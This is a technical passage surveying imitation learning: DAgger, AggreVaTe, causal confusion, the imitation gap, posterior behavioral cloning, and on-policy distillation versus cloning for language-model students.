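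Several variants reduce the burden on the expert. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, describes ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help only in states that are unfamiliar or where it is likely to fail. In HG-DAgger, a person watches and takes control when the policy performs badly. However, both methods depend on the robot or the person detecting trouble in time.

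The expert is often a computer program, which can label any number of states. It may have information that the learner lacks, such as the exact position of a hidden object. Its labels are then correct, but the learner cannot fully predict them from what it observes, which again raises $\varepsilon_N$.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games and a reading task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person supplied steering labels for a kart moving at constant speed on a track that floats in space. The learner computed its steering as a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel colour image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. After 20 rounds, SMILe's policy still fell off the track about twice per lap. DAgger's policy almost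 never fell off after five rounds, and never did after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The learner received a description of the area around Mario and predicted which of four buttons to press. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Mario travelled 2,980 units on average under DAgger's policy, or 3,030 if the expert shared control in the early rounds. Cloning stopped improving well below that level because the planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The training data therefore had no examples of what to do when Mario was standing right against one, and the clone often got stuck there.

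The reading task was to identify handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous predicted letter as a clue. DAgger made less difference here:

| Training method | Letters correct |
|---|---|
| Each letter on its own | 82% |
| Cloning, with the correct previous letter as a clue | 83.6% |
| DAgger, with the predicted previous letter as a clue | 85.5% |

A wrong prediction for one letter affects only one of the clues to the next. The program still has the next letter's image, so errors have little chance to compound. Labelling also takes no extra work in this task, because the correct spelling is known whatever the program has predicted so far.

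A more recent robotics experiment separates the value of the learner's states from the value of extra labels. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. The arm often blocked the camera's view, but the expert program knew the position of every object. They compared labels on the expert's states with labels on the learner's, using the same amount of training for each.

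| Number of labels | Success with the teacher's states only | Success with the student's states |
|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | 66.7% | 87.8% |
| 111,555 | 78.8% | 90.7% (DAgger, both kinds of state) |

Labelling the states the student visited helped more than collecting four times as many labels on the teacher's states. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round, which raised success from 66.7% to 87.1%. This suggests that a little interaction can be enough, at least for a task that takes about 15 pushes.

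### When some mistakes cost more than others

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, however serious the consequences. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. If the car drives off the cliff at once, the expert's label from then on is always "go straight", which is easy to imitate. Over 100 steps, a policy that does this may disagree with the expert only once, an error rate of 1%. A policy that stays on the road but makes harmless steering errors 5% of the time has five times the error rate, so DAgger may prefer the policy that drives off the cliff.

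Their algorithm AggreVaTe ("aggregate values to imitate") therefore records what an action costs instead of which action the expert prefers. To collect one example, it

1. picks a time step $t$ at random and runs the current policy until then,
2. tries some action, possibly a random one,
3. lets the expert control the rest of the episode, and
4. records the state, the action and the total cost from step $t$ onwards.

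It then trains a policy to choose actions with low recorded costs, adds new examples from that policy's rollouts, and repeats. One simple policy predicts the cost of each action and chooses the action with the lowest prediction. Training now penalises driving off the cliff heavily and harmless deviations very little. After enough rounds, the lost return is at most $H$ times the average extra cost of the best policy's choices on the collected data. This bound has no separate factor $u$ because the recorded costs already include the damage each action does.

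This information is harder to collect than action labels. AggreVaTe needs to observe costs, which DAgger does not, and in its basic form it learns the cost of only one action per episode, whereas DAgger gets a label for every step. The costs can also mislead the learner because they are measured with the expert taking over after the action. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe road. The expert drives the short road without difficulty, so turning onto it has a low cost. A learner that cannot drive as precisely will follow the expert's costs onto the short road and eventually fall, even though it could have driven the safe one.

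### DAgger for language-model agents

A language model that fixes software bugs works in turns. It searches files, edits code and runs tests, and each result becomes part of its next input, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far student models cloned from an expert drifted from it. They compared numerical representations of the students' and the expert's histories, and found that the gap widened sharply between about the tenth and thirtieth turns and then kept growing.

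To address this, the researchers let the student begin each task and had the expert take over at a random turn. They kept only episodes whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student on the expert's turns. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real bug reports with automatic tests for the fix. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 40.0% of the tasks after training on 961 mixed episodes and 2,000 ordinary demonstrations, compared with 36.0% after 3,000 ordinary demonstrations. The student's states were useful only with the expert's actions as labels. When the researchers trained the student on its own turns as well, it solved only 31.8%, hardly more than the 31.2% it had solved before this training.

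*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, May 2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. A random draw decided whether the teacher or the student acted at each turn, but the teacher always supplied the label. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three. Each round covered 512 tasks, and the researchers discarded episodes that did not end with a valid submission. They updated the student on each new batch instead of retraining it on all the data.

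They also tested an "AggreVaTe-style" version, in which the student worked on the task for up to 40 turns and then the teacher finished it. This version generated episodes as AggreVaTe does, but the labels were still the teacher's actions, not costs. The table shows the percentage solved of the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the researchers could run.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
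|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning of successful teacher episodes | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style | 27.3 | 29.8 |

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own outputs, with the teacher's probabilities as the target. DAgger beat it by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger. With 466 tasks, the standard error of such a difference is nearly three points if the two results are independent, so neither lead is conclusive by itself, though DAgger was ahead in both cases. The poor result for reinforcement learning is weak evidence against it, because it trained on only 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods.

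Other measurements support the advantage over cloning. With equal numbers of training samples, the smaller DAgger student reached 26% on a 100-task subset, while the cloned student peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19%. Li and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between student and teacher, with the student first, in states the student visited. It stayed near 0.10 for the DAgger student. For the clone, it fell from 0.27 to 0.10 but then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, so the clone was drifting away from the teacher in its own states while it trained on more of the teacher's episodes.

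This version of DAgger still keeps the student close to the teacher's path. Even in the last round, the chance that the student takes any five given turns in a row is only about 1%, so it rarely reaches the states that a long run of its own mistakes would lead to. The 2011 theory also requires the teacher's share of turns to approach zero, which it never does here. Li and colleagues argue that the high share avoids wasting labels on hopeless episodes early in training, and the student did learn faster at first than with on-policy distillation. They did not report whether lowering the share further would have helped.

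*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) raises a different objection to DAgger for language-model agents. A robot's steering error is visible at once, but whether an agent was right to open a particular file may become clear only many turns later. A teacher that has to label every turn will sometimes be wrong, and a student trained with DAgger learns those errors too. Lauffer and colleagues could filter out many of them because the expert finished each episode and the tests checked the result, which isn't possible when the expert's labels are never carried out.

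## What do demonstrations leave out?

Having the expert label the states the learner visits removes covariate shift, but each label is still only an action. It does not show how much worse a different action would have been, what prompted the expert's choice, or what the expert knew at the time. Cloning can also rule out actions the expert takes only occasionally, which makes later reinforcement learning harder. More demonstrations of the same kind solve only some of these problems.

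### Which mistakes matter

Cloning, like DAgger in the example of the car near a cliff, penalises a fatal mistake no more than a harmless one, because the learner never observes the reward. This does no harm if the clone can match the expert exactly. If it lacks the data or capacity to do so, it has to make some mistakes, and the loss does not favour harmless mistakes over fatal ones.

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the missing reward, a function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. A typical algorithm starts with an initial reward function, trains a policy to maximise it, and compares the policy's rollouts with the demonstrations. It then lowers the reward for whatever the policy does more often than the expert, and repeats. The resulting reward function also applies in states the expert never visited, and an engineer can use it to train a new policy if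 the dynamics change.

Every round contains a reinforcement-learning problem, however, so the learner again faces exploration and credit assignment, and it needs a simulator or many real rollouts. A related method called GAIL trains the policy until its rollouts resemble the demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reports that on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well as the paper's own method did after a few dozen. On three Atari games, GAIL never did better than chance.

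Demonstrations also fit many reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrations, because it makes every policy optimal. An expert who never drives off a cliff would behave the same way whether the penalty for falling was 100 units or a million. An algorithm that infers the reward from demonstrations therefore needs a further assumption, such as that experts make mistakes less often when the penalty is larger. The frequency of each mistake then indicates the size of its penalty, but a flawless expert provides no such evidence.

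### Copying an effect instead of a cause

De Haan and colleagues give an example in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which gives it a low training error, but on the road it fails to brake for pedestrians. The second network has less information but drives well. The first network's problem is called causal confusion.

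The driver's previous action can mislead a clone in the same way. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions per second and switches between accelerating and braking every five seconds. A policy that repeats the previous action agrees with the driver 98% of the time, but it would never switch if it drove on its own.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the learner's input in two control tasks and three Atari games, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. Clones given this information either needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, it lowered both the loss on held-out demonstrations and the reward. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, which compared a clone that was given the car's past positions with one that wasn't. The clone with the history predicted held-out actions better, but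 it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

Researchers disagree about whether this is a problem of causation. Spencer and colleagues point out that the learner observes all the relevant variables, so there is no hidden common cause. In the brake-light example, the recordings show that the driver isn't responding to the light, because it is still off when the driver starts braking and still on when the driver stops braking. With enough of these moments and a policy class that contains the expert, cloning would learn to ignore the light. But these moments are rare, so a clone with limited data or capacity can achieve a low loss while getting them wrong. Its mistakes then affect its next input, which Spencer and colleagues regard as ordinary covariate shift.

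Their argument is convincing for the brake light but does not cover causes that really are hidden. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot in a maze where wind disturbs its compass. Ordinary clones treat the wind's effect on the compass as a change of heading, and turn into walls when the wind changes direction. Methods that account for the causal structure ignore the compass and navigate by the robot's position and movements.

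If nobody knows which input is misleading, the learner can experiment. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs, then searched for the subset that worked best. They either ran the policies and compared their returns, or asked the expert about states where the policies disagreed most. In the two control tasks, asking the expert earned more reward than DAgger and took far fewer questions. On Atari, only comparing returns helped. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had added the misleading input themselves.

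Other remedies need no interaction during training. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets reliance on the previous action, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to guide the network's attention.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A clone can also draw false conclusions from its own past actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in the recordings, opening a box always leads to the prize. A sequence model trained on them has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

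Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. A model of the expert's behaviour updates its beliefs by

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ belongs in the update if the expert chose the action, because the expert knew $\theta$. If the model produced the action without access to $\theta$, the action is not evidence about $\theta$, and the update should omit the factor. Statisticians call this treating the action as an intervention.

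The mistake can outweigh direct evidence. In another of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely if machine 3 is the best as it is otherwise, but the expert would play machine 3 six times as often if it were the best. The model combines these two factors and assigns machine 3 twice the probability of any other machine. A correct update would make it only a third as likely as any other. If the model plays machine 3 again and loses, the odds it assigns to that machine double again.

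Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each kind of update. The deluded model settled on the best machine in only one run, while the model with the correct update found it in all three. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar problem for 2,000 steps and varied the reliability of the expert and the feedback. Small changes in reliability could determine whether cloning matched the expert or repeated its first random choice forever. Cloning worked under more conditions when the expert made more mistakes, probably because an unreliable expert's choices are weaker evidence.

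Language models can make the same error. Ortega and colleagues invent a conversation in which a fast-food chatbot says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction, and later repeats the claim. People who write such a sentence have usually seen the menu, so a model that imitates them can treat its own sentence as evidence that cheeseburgers are on the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear.

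Their remedy is for the model to choose its own actions during training while the expert shows what it would have done at each step. The procedure resembles DAgger, but it targets delusions, which can persist with unlimited data and any network. DAgger corrects for covariate shift, and a clone that can predict the expert perfectly gains little from that correction. Recordings alone are generally not enough for the remedy. Once the model departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a case where the hidden fact was different.

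### When the expert knows which door to open

Correcting the model's beliefs about its own actions does not teach it to look for information the expert already has. For example, a room has two doors and a window, and a coin toss decides which door has a reward of 1 behind it. Opening the window reveals the right door but reduces the return by 0.1. The expert knows which door is right, so it goes straight there without opening the window and gets a return of 1.

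Every episode looks the same to the learner at the start, but the expert opens the left door half the time and the right door the other half. The clone minimises log loss by also opening each door half the time, which gives an expected return of 0.5. Opening the window first would give 0.9, but the expert never does this, so more demonstrations wouldn't teach the clone to do it. DAgger doesn't help either, because the expert's label at the start is always a door.

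Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general rule. If the learner sees only $f(s)$ in state $s$, the best-fitting clone is

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^{E}(a \mid s) \;\big|\; f(s) = o\big]$$

Behaviour cloning learns the average of the expert's policy over all the states that look the same to the learner. The difference between this average and the expert's policy is the *imitation gap*, which is another failure of realizability.

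When the expert acts on information the clone lacks, the clone can do worse than if it did nothing. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, a learner faces four doors. One requires a long code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every episode. The expert knows which door gives 2, but its clone doesn't, so it picks one of the three at random and gets an average reward of −2/3. Reinforcement learning could in principle discover the code, but starting from the clone makes this harder because the learner must first unlearn opening the other doors.

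*IGDrivSim* (2024) uses a maze experiment to confirm that the difference in information is the cause. A clone with a limited view failed to learn the best policy for that view from an expert who saw the whole maze, but quickly learned it from an expert with the same limited view. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models when the teacher sees a reference answer that the student cannot.

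One remedy, from Weihs and colleagues, is to train a second policy to copy the expert from the learner's observations. The learner imitates the expert where this copy succeeds and relies more on reward where it fails. In the two-door room, no copy can predict the expert's door, so the learner would use the reward and could discover the window. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) needs no rewards during training, but the designer has to specify beliefs about the cost of exploring. *RAIL* (2026) instead changes the teacher so that it acts only on information the student can also obtain. In the two-door room, this teacher would have to open the window itself, which the student could learn to imitate.

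Some robot systems first predict a video of the future and then infer the action that leads to it. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proved that with unlimited demonstrations and exact training, such a system learns the same policy as ordinary cloning. It predicts what happens after the expert's usual actions, but finding a better policy requires predicting what would happen after other actions. Yu also constructed a family of problems in which every method that learns only from demonstrations can fall short of the best policy, while a single informative experiment is enough to find it.

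### Actions the clone never tries

Engineers often improve a cloned policy by reinforcement learning, which works only if the policy sometimes takes the better actions. Suppose a demonstrator grasps a cup by its handle 10% of the time, and the data contains ten grasps from the same state. There is a 35% chance that none of them uses the handle. A clone that copies the observed frequencies would then never use it, so reinforcement learning on the clone's rollouts could not reveal whether the handle grasp works better.

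Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, measure this with a coverage parameter $\gamma$, the largest number for which

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\,\pi^{E}(a \mid s)$$

for every state and action. If $\gamma = 0.1$, the learner may need ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try a particular action. They proved that with too few demonstrations, cloning can have at least a 50% chance of missing an action that it needs to match the demonstrator. Further practice with the clone cannot then reveal the missing action.

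Adding a little randomness everywhere would restore coverage, but it also causes mistakes in states where the clone already knows what to do. To keep the clone's performance guarantee, the randomness must shrink as the demonstrations accumulate, so missing actions become very rare. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add randomness where the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. They treat all policies as equally likely at first and average over them according to how well they explain the data. If state $s$ appears $N(s)$ times, with action $a$ chosen $N(s,a)$ times out of $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, the result is

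$$\frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+|\mathcal{A}|}$$

With two possible grasps and ten examples that never show the handle, the handle grasp gets a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. After 1,000 such examples, its probability falls to about 0.1%. A suitable mixture of this policy and the ordinary clone has the same performance guarantee as cloning, up to a constant factor. For actions the demonstrator rarely takes, the mixture's coverage is of order $1/(|\mathcal{A}|+H)$, ignoring logarithms. There is also a proof that no method with the same performance guarantee can do much better than $1/|\mathcal{A}|$ in general.

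Robots have continuous actions, so counting does not work. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train several networks on resampled versions of the data and measure how much their predictions differ in each state. They add noise of about that size to the recorded actions and train an ordinary diffusion policy on the result. Too much noise hurt performance, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, but this method adds most of the noise in states where the networks' predictions differ most.

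To test the policies, the researchers collected 2,000 rollouts from each and used the successes and failures to train a network that estimates how good each action is. At each step, the robot then sampled several actions from the policy and took the one with the highest estimate. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Cloning, before | Posterior cloning, before | Cloning, after | Equal noise everywhere, after | Posterior cloning, after |
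|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 71.0 | 69.7 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Robomimic Can | 43.1 | 44.7 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 17.9 | 18.1 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2 | 23.5 | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

Posterior cloning started at about the same level as ordinary cloning but improved much more on Libero, where one policy had to learn all 16 tasks. The gains on Can and Square were smaller, and simple noise did nearly as well on Can.

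The researchers trained both kinds of policy on a real robot arm, using ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice rollouts, the ordinary clone improved from 3 successes in 20 attempts to 5, and the posterior clone from 7 to 13. When they replaced the corn with a banana that the robot only had to pick up, the ordinary clone went from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. With only 20 attempts each, the final difference on the banana task could be due to chance.

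Another test on Lift suggests why the method helps. When the ordinary clone collected the rollouts and the posterior clone proposed the actions at the end, success was 82.7%, about the same as when the posterior clone did both. With the roles swapped, success was only 29.4%. The benefit in this test came from a more varied choice of actions, not from better data. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether their method would also help language models.

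### Stopping when the dynamics change

Demonstrations from one environment may not show how to act in another. A car that learned on dry roads may have no useful experience of snow, but an ordinary clone still has to choose an action. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) allows the policy to stop instead. The method uses ordinary demonstrations from the original environment and state-only recordings of the same expert in the new one, such as dashcam footage without the steering commands.

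For deterministic policies, the algorithm keeps every policy that agrees with all the demonstrations. It runs one of them and uses a few others as validators. The car continues as long as all the validators choose the same action as the running policy, and stops as soon as one disagrees, because the demonstrations then don't determine what the expert would do.

A few validators are enough, by a symmetry argument. Suppose an engineer draws 99 validators at random from the remaining policies, and the expert's policy is another random draw. The expert's policy would then be the first of the 100 to disagree with the running policy in at most 1% of drives, so one of the validators would almost always stop the car in time. The expert's policy is not a random draw, but Goel and colleagues use game theory to show that there is a way of choosing validators that gives the same protection whichever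 remaining policy is the expert's.

With $n$ recordings from each environment, the chance of stopping in the original environment is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The same bound, multiplied by the largest possible cost of an episode, limits the extra cost in the new environment before the policy stops. As in the result of Foster and colleagues, the horizon has no separate effect. Policies that act at random need more data, because small differences from the expert can accumulate without any clear disagreement.

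The policy may still stop very often in the new environment if the change is large. The basic guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the policy stops, even if the car is in the middle of a motorway. Goel and colleagues therefore analyse a second version in which the expert takes over and performance is measured over the whole episode, so the policy must hand over while the expert can still recover. Both versions need recordings from the new environment in advance, so neither covers conditions nobody has recorded.

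## Why does training on a language model's own outputs often beat cloning?

If a student model can represent its teacher, the log-loss theorem of Foster and colleagues leaves little room for improving on cloning, however long the responses are. Yet on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own responses instead of the teacher's, often works better, as it did in the bug-fixing experiments of Li, Qiang and colleagues.

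Researchers have offered several explanations. The student may be unable to represent the teacher, the teacher may make random mistakes, or cloning may damage abilities the student already had. On-policy distillation also changes both the text the student trains on and the way training compares the student with the teacher, and many experiments don't show which change accounts for the improvement.

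### Whose text, and which divergence?

One round of on-policy distillation works as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given to each token at that point.
3. The update makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

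The usual objective is the KL divergence from the student's distribution over responses to the teacher's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi}\,\Vert\, P^{\pi^{E}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi^{E}(y_h\mid s_h)}\Big]$$

Here $s_h$ is the prompt plus the first $h-1$ tokens of the response $y$. This divergence is the reverse KL. Cloning minimises the forward KL, which puts the teacher's distribution first and averages over text the teacher wrote.

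The direction matters when the student cannot match the teacher. Suppose a teacher solves an equation by factoring in 49% of its responses and by a formula in another 49%. In the remaining 2%, it switches method halfway, in either order, and gets a wrong answer. The student can write both halves of either solution but is too small to track which method it started with, so it chooses the method for each half independently, using factoring with probability $p$ each time.

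| Student | Correct responses | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$ | 50% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| $p = 0.976$ | 95% | 2.96 | 0.67 |

The forward KL is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where the student uses both methods as often as the teacher does, but half of its responses mix them and are wrong. The reverse KL is lowest at about $p = 0.976$ (or 0.024), where the student nearly always uses one method. A student that could keep track of its method would bring both divergences to zero by copying the teacher exactly, so the direction of the KL would not affect the final result.

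A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token can compute either the forward or the reverse KL on either model's text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) explain in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that the usual pairings, forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's, are convenient because the token-level divergences then add up to the divergence between whole responses.

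### Students that cannot copy their teacher

Misspecification caused the problem in the equation example. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue that misspecification is also the main reason on-policy distillation beats cloning. To test this, they improved a small language model with reinforcement learning and used the improved model as the teacher and the original as the student. The two models differed only in their weights, so the student's policy class was certain to contain the teacher.

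They used three sets of tasks. In Countdown, the model has to write an equation that reaches a target number from three or four given numbers. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and DeepScaleR contains harder mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. On all three, SFT on the teacher's responses matched the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was no more accurate and learned no faster.

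SFT did much worse when the demonstrations came from elsewhere, falling well short of the expert on both tasks. For Countdown, Zhang and colleagues trained the student on the solutions supplied with the dataset. For GSM8K, they used responses from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. These demonstrations also differ from the student's own writing in style and in how much reasoning they spell out, so representational capacity may not be the only cause. The comparison also didn't include on-policy distillation from the same outside experts. The experiment shows a case in which cloning is enough, but Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier studies to show that on-policy distillation does better in other cases.

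They also proved that cloning can fail under misspecification even at $H = 1$, where errors cannot compound. For example, each question might have three possible answers. The teacher gives a compact, correct argument 99% of the time, but the student is not able to write it. The student can write only two longer arguments, one right and one wrong, and which is right depends on the question. The teacher writes the right one 1% of the time and never writes the wrong one.

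With 50 demonstrations of a question, there is a 61% chance that none contains the longer correct argument. The student then has to guess, so it gets about 30% of such questions wrong. In general, if the teacher gives the student's best answer a probability of $1/C$, any method that learns from $n$ demonstrations can face a loss of order

$$\min\Big\{1,\; \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{n}\Big\}$$

On-policy distillation avoids this problem. When the student generates one of the longer arguments, the teacher assigns it a probability of 1% if the argument is right and zero if it is wrong. That probability supplies the missing information, though demonstrations that listed the teacher's probabilities for all three answers would supply it too. Real responses have too many possible texts to list, so someone has to choose which ones to check. Sampling from the student selects texts that it can actually write.

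A student can also do well while remaining very different from its teacher, if its limits don't affect what earns reward. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller model distilled from it, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The frequency of the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but accuracy differed by only 5.5.

They illustrate this with an example in which actions are points on a plane and any point above the horizontal axis earns a reward. The teacher aims at $(-2, 2)$ with some random scatter. A student that can aim only along the vertical axis settles on $(0, 2)$ and succeeds 97.7% of the time. A student that can aim only along the diagonal $y = x$ settles on $(0, 0)$ and succeeds half the time. The two KL divergences are equal in this example, so a clone with unlimited data would settle on the same points. The example therefore explains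 when a student can succeed by imitating a teacher it cannot match, but not why on-policy training should work better.

The choice of teacher matters for similar reasons. Zhang and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-parameter models into the same small student. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which had been through additional reinforcement learning, raised the student's AIME accuracy from 25.0% to 32.8%, while the other teacher raised it only to 27.1%. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from a teacher with this extra training works even on problems the teacher cannot solve, whereas a teacher with the same training recipe as the student doesn't help even on problems it can solve. The benefit therefore can't come just from learning correct answers. The paper attributes it to the pattern of the teacher's uncertainty.

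### Teachers that make random mistakes

Ved Sriraman, Peihan Liu, Daniel Hsu and Adam Block propose a different explanation in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. In their model, the teacher follows a good policy $\pi^{E}$ most of the time but takes a random action with probability $\eta$ at each step:

$$\pi^{E}_{\eta}(a\mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^{E}(a\mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of the random actions. The log-loss theorem still applies, but it only guarantees that the clone will match the teacher that wrote the data, mistakes included. Sriraman and colleagues measure the student against the clean expert $\pi^{E}$ instead.

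For a deterministic clean expert, they proved that cloning needs a number of demonstrations of order

$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\text{permitted loss}}$$

If 2% of the tokens are random and responses are 200 tokens long, the first factor is about 59. At 1,000 tokens it exceeds 600 million. The factor is this large because only 1.8% of 200-token demonstrations contain no random token, and in the worst case a demonstration contains nothing useful after its first mistake. Provably, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, even if it knows exactly how the noise works. Real mistakes are often less damaging, since a typo rarely ruins the rest of an argument.

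The exponential growth disappears if the student writes the text and the noisy teacher only suggests a next token at each point. The suggestions never enter the text, so a bad one spoils only one label, and about 98% of the labels are good however long the response is. In general, the number of rounds grows no faster than $H^2$. For a deterministic clean expert, it does not depend on $H$, even if the student doesn't know the noise, provided the noise is not too strong or too concentrated on one action.

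To test this, Sriraman and colleagues trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each running sum. The noisy teacher drew a random digit at 20% of the steps, and after its first wrong sum it wrote only random digits. Only 0.3% of its demonstrations were free of errors. A student cloned from them learned nothing useful, and standard on-policy distillation also failed with either KL divergence. Their method, NAIL, made the student write its most probable token at every step instead of sampling, and it reached perfect accuracy with both divergences.

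On this task, the result depended on the training text, not on the direction of the divergence. Text from the student was not good enough if it contained random slips. The experiment was designed so that the teacher's suggestions were useless after any slip. This severe form of noise represents a reasoning error that ruins everything after it. With a noise-free teacher, the student learned fastest by cloning. In some intermediate settings, a little noise helped cloning, probably because it showed the student some unusual states.

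The second test used GSM8K, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 270 million. Sriraman and colleagues controlled the noise by changing the sampling temperature; a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. The teacher solved 59.9% of the test problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4, where it often produced strings of random characters. At temperature 1, all the on-policy methods did far better than cloning, and the two that used the forward KL reached about 40%. The student was much smaller than the teacher, so misspecification could explain that result without noise.

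With the teacher's temperature set to 4, cloning and standard on-policy distillation reduced the student's accuracy from 9.1% to zero. The paper's main text reports that NAIL still worked with the reverse KL, and its appendix reports that both versions of NAIL eventually passed the starting level. This noise is artificial, because raising the temperature doesn't change the teacher's ranking of tokens, and a developer with such a teacher would lower the temperature.

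### When teacher and student share an architecture

The two explanations imply different results when the teacher has the same architecture as the student. To motivate their noise model, Sriraman and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that on-policy distillation still beats SFT when such a teacher is trained with RL, even though nothing is misspecified. Zhang and colleagues tested teachers of this kind and found no advantage for on-policy distillation.

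When a student and teacher share an architecture, some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher, but training may not find that setting from where the student starts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Countdown and GSM8K, the teachers were only about 300 reinforcement-learning steps away from their students, which is probably an easy distance for SFT to cover. Teachers with a different training history could be harder to copy.

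Their results also suggest that noise mattered little on these tasks. If noise had been a serious obstacle, a student trained on-policy might have outperformed its teacher, but none did. However, they used the standard algorithm, not NAIL, and they tested all models with settings that exclude the least likely tokens, which removes much of the noise regardless of the training method.

*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) independently found that on-policy distillation beat off-policy distillation by less than one percentage point when teacher and student came from the same base model, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' result. But the lead grew to 28.4 points in the most extreme pairing of a weak teacher with a strong student.

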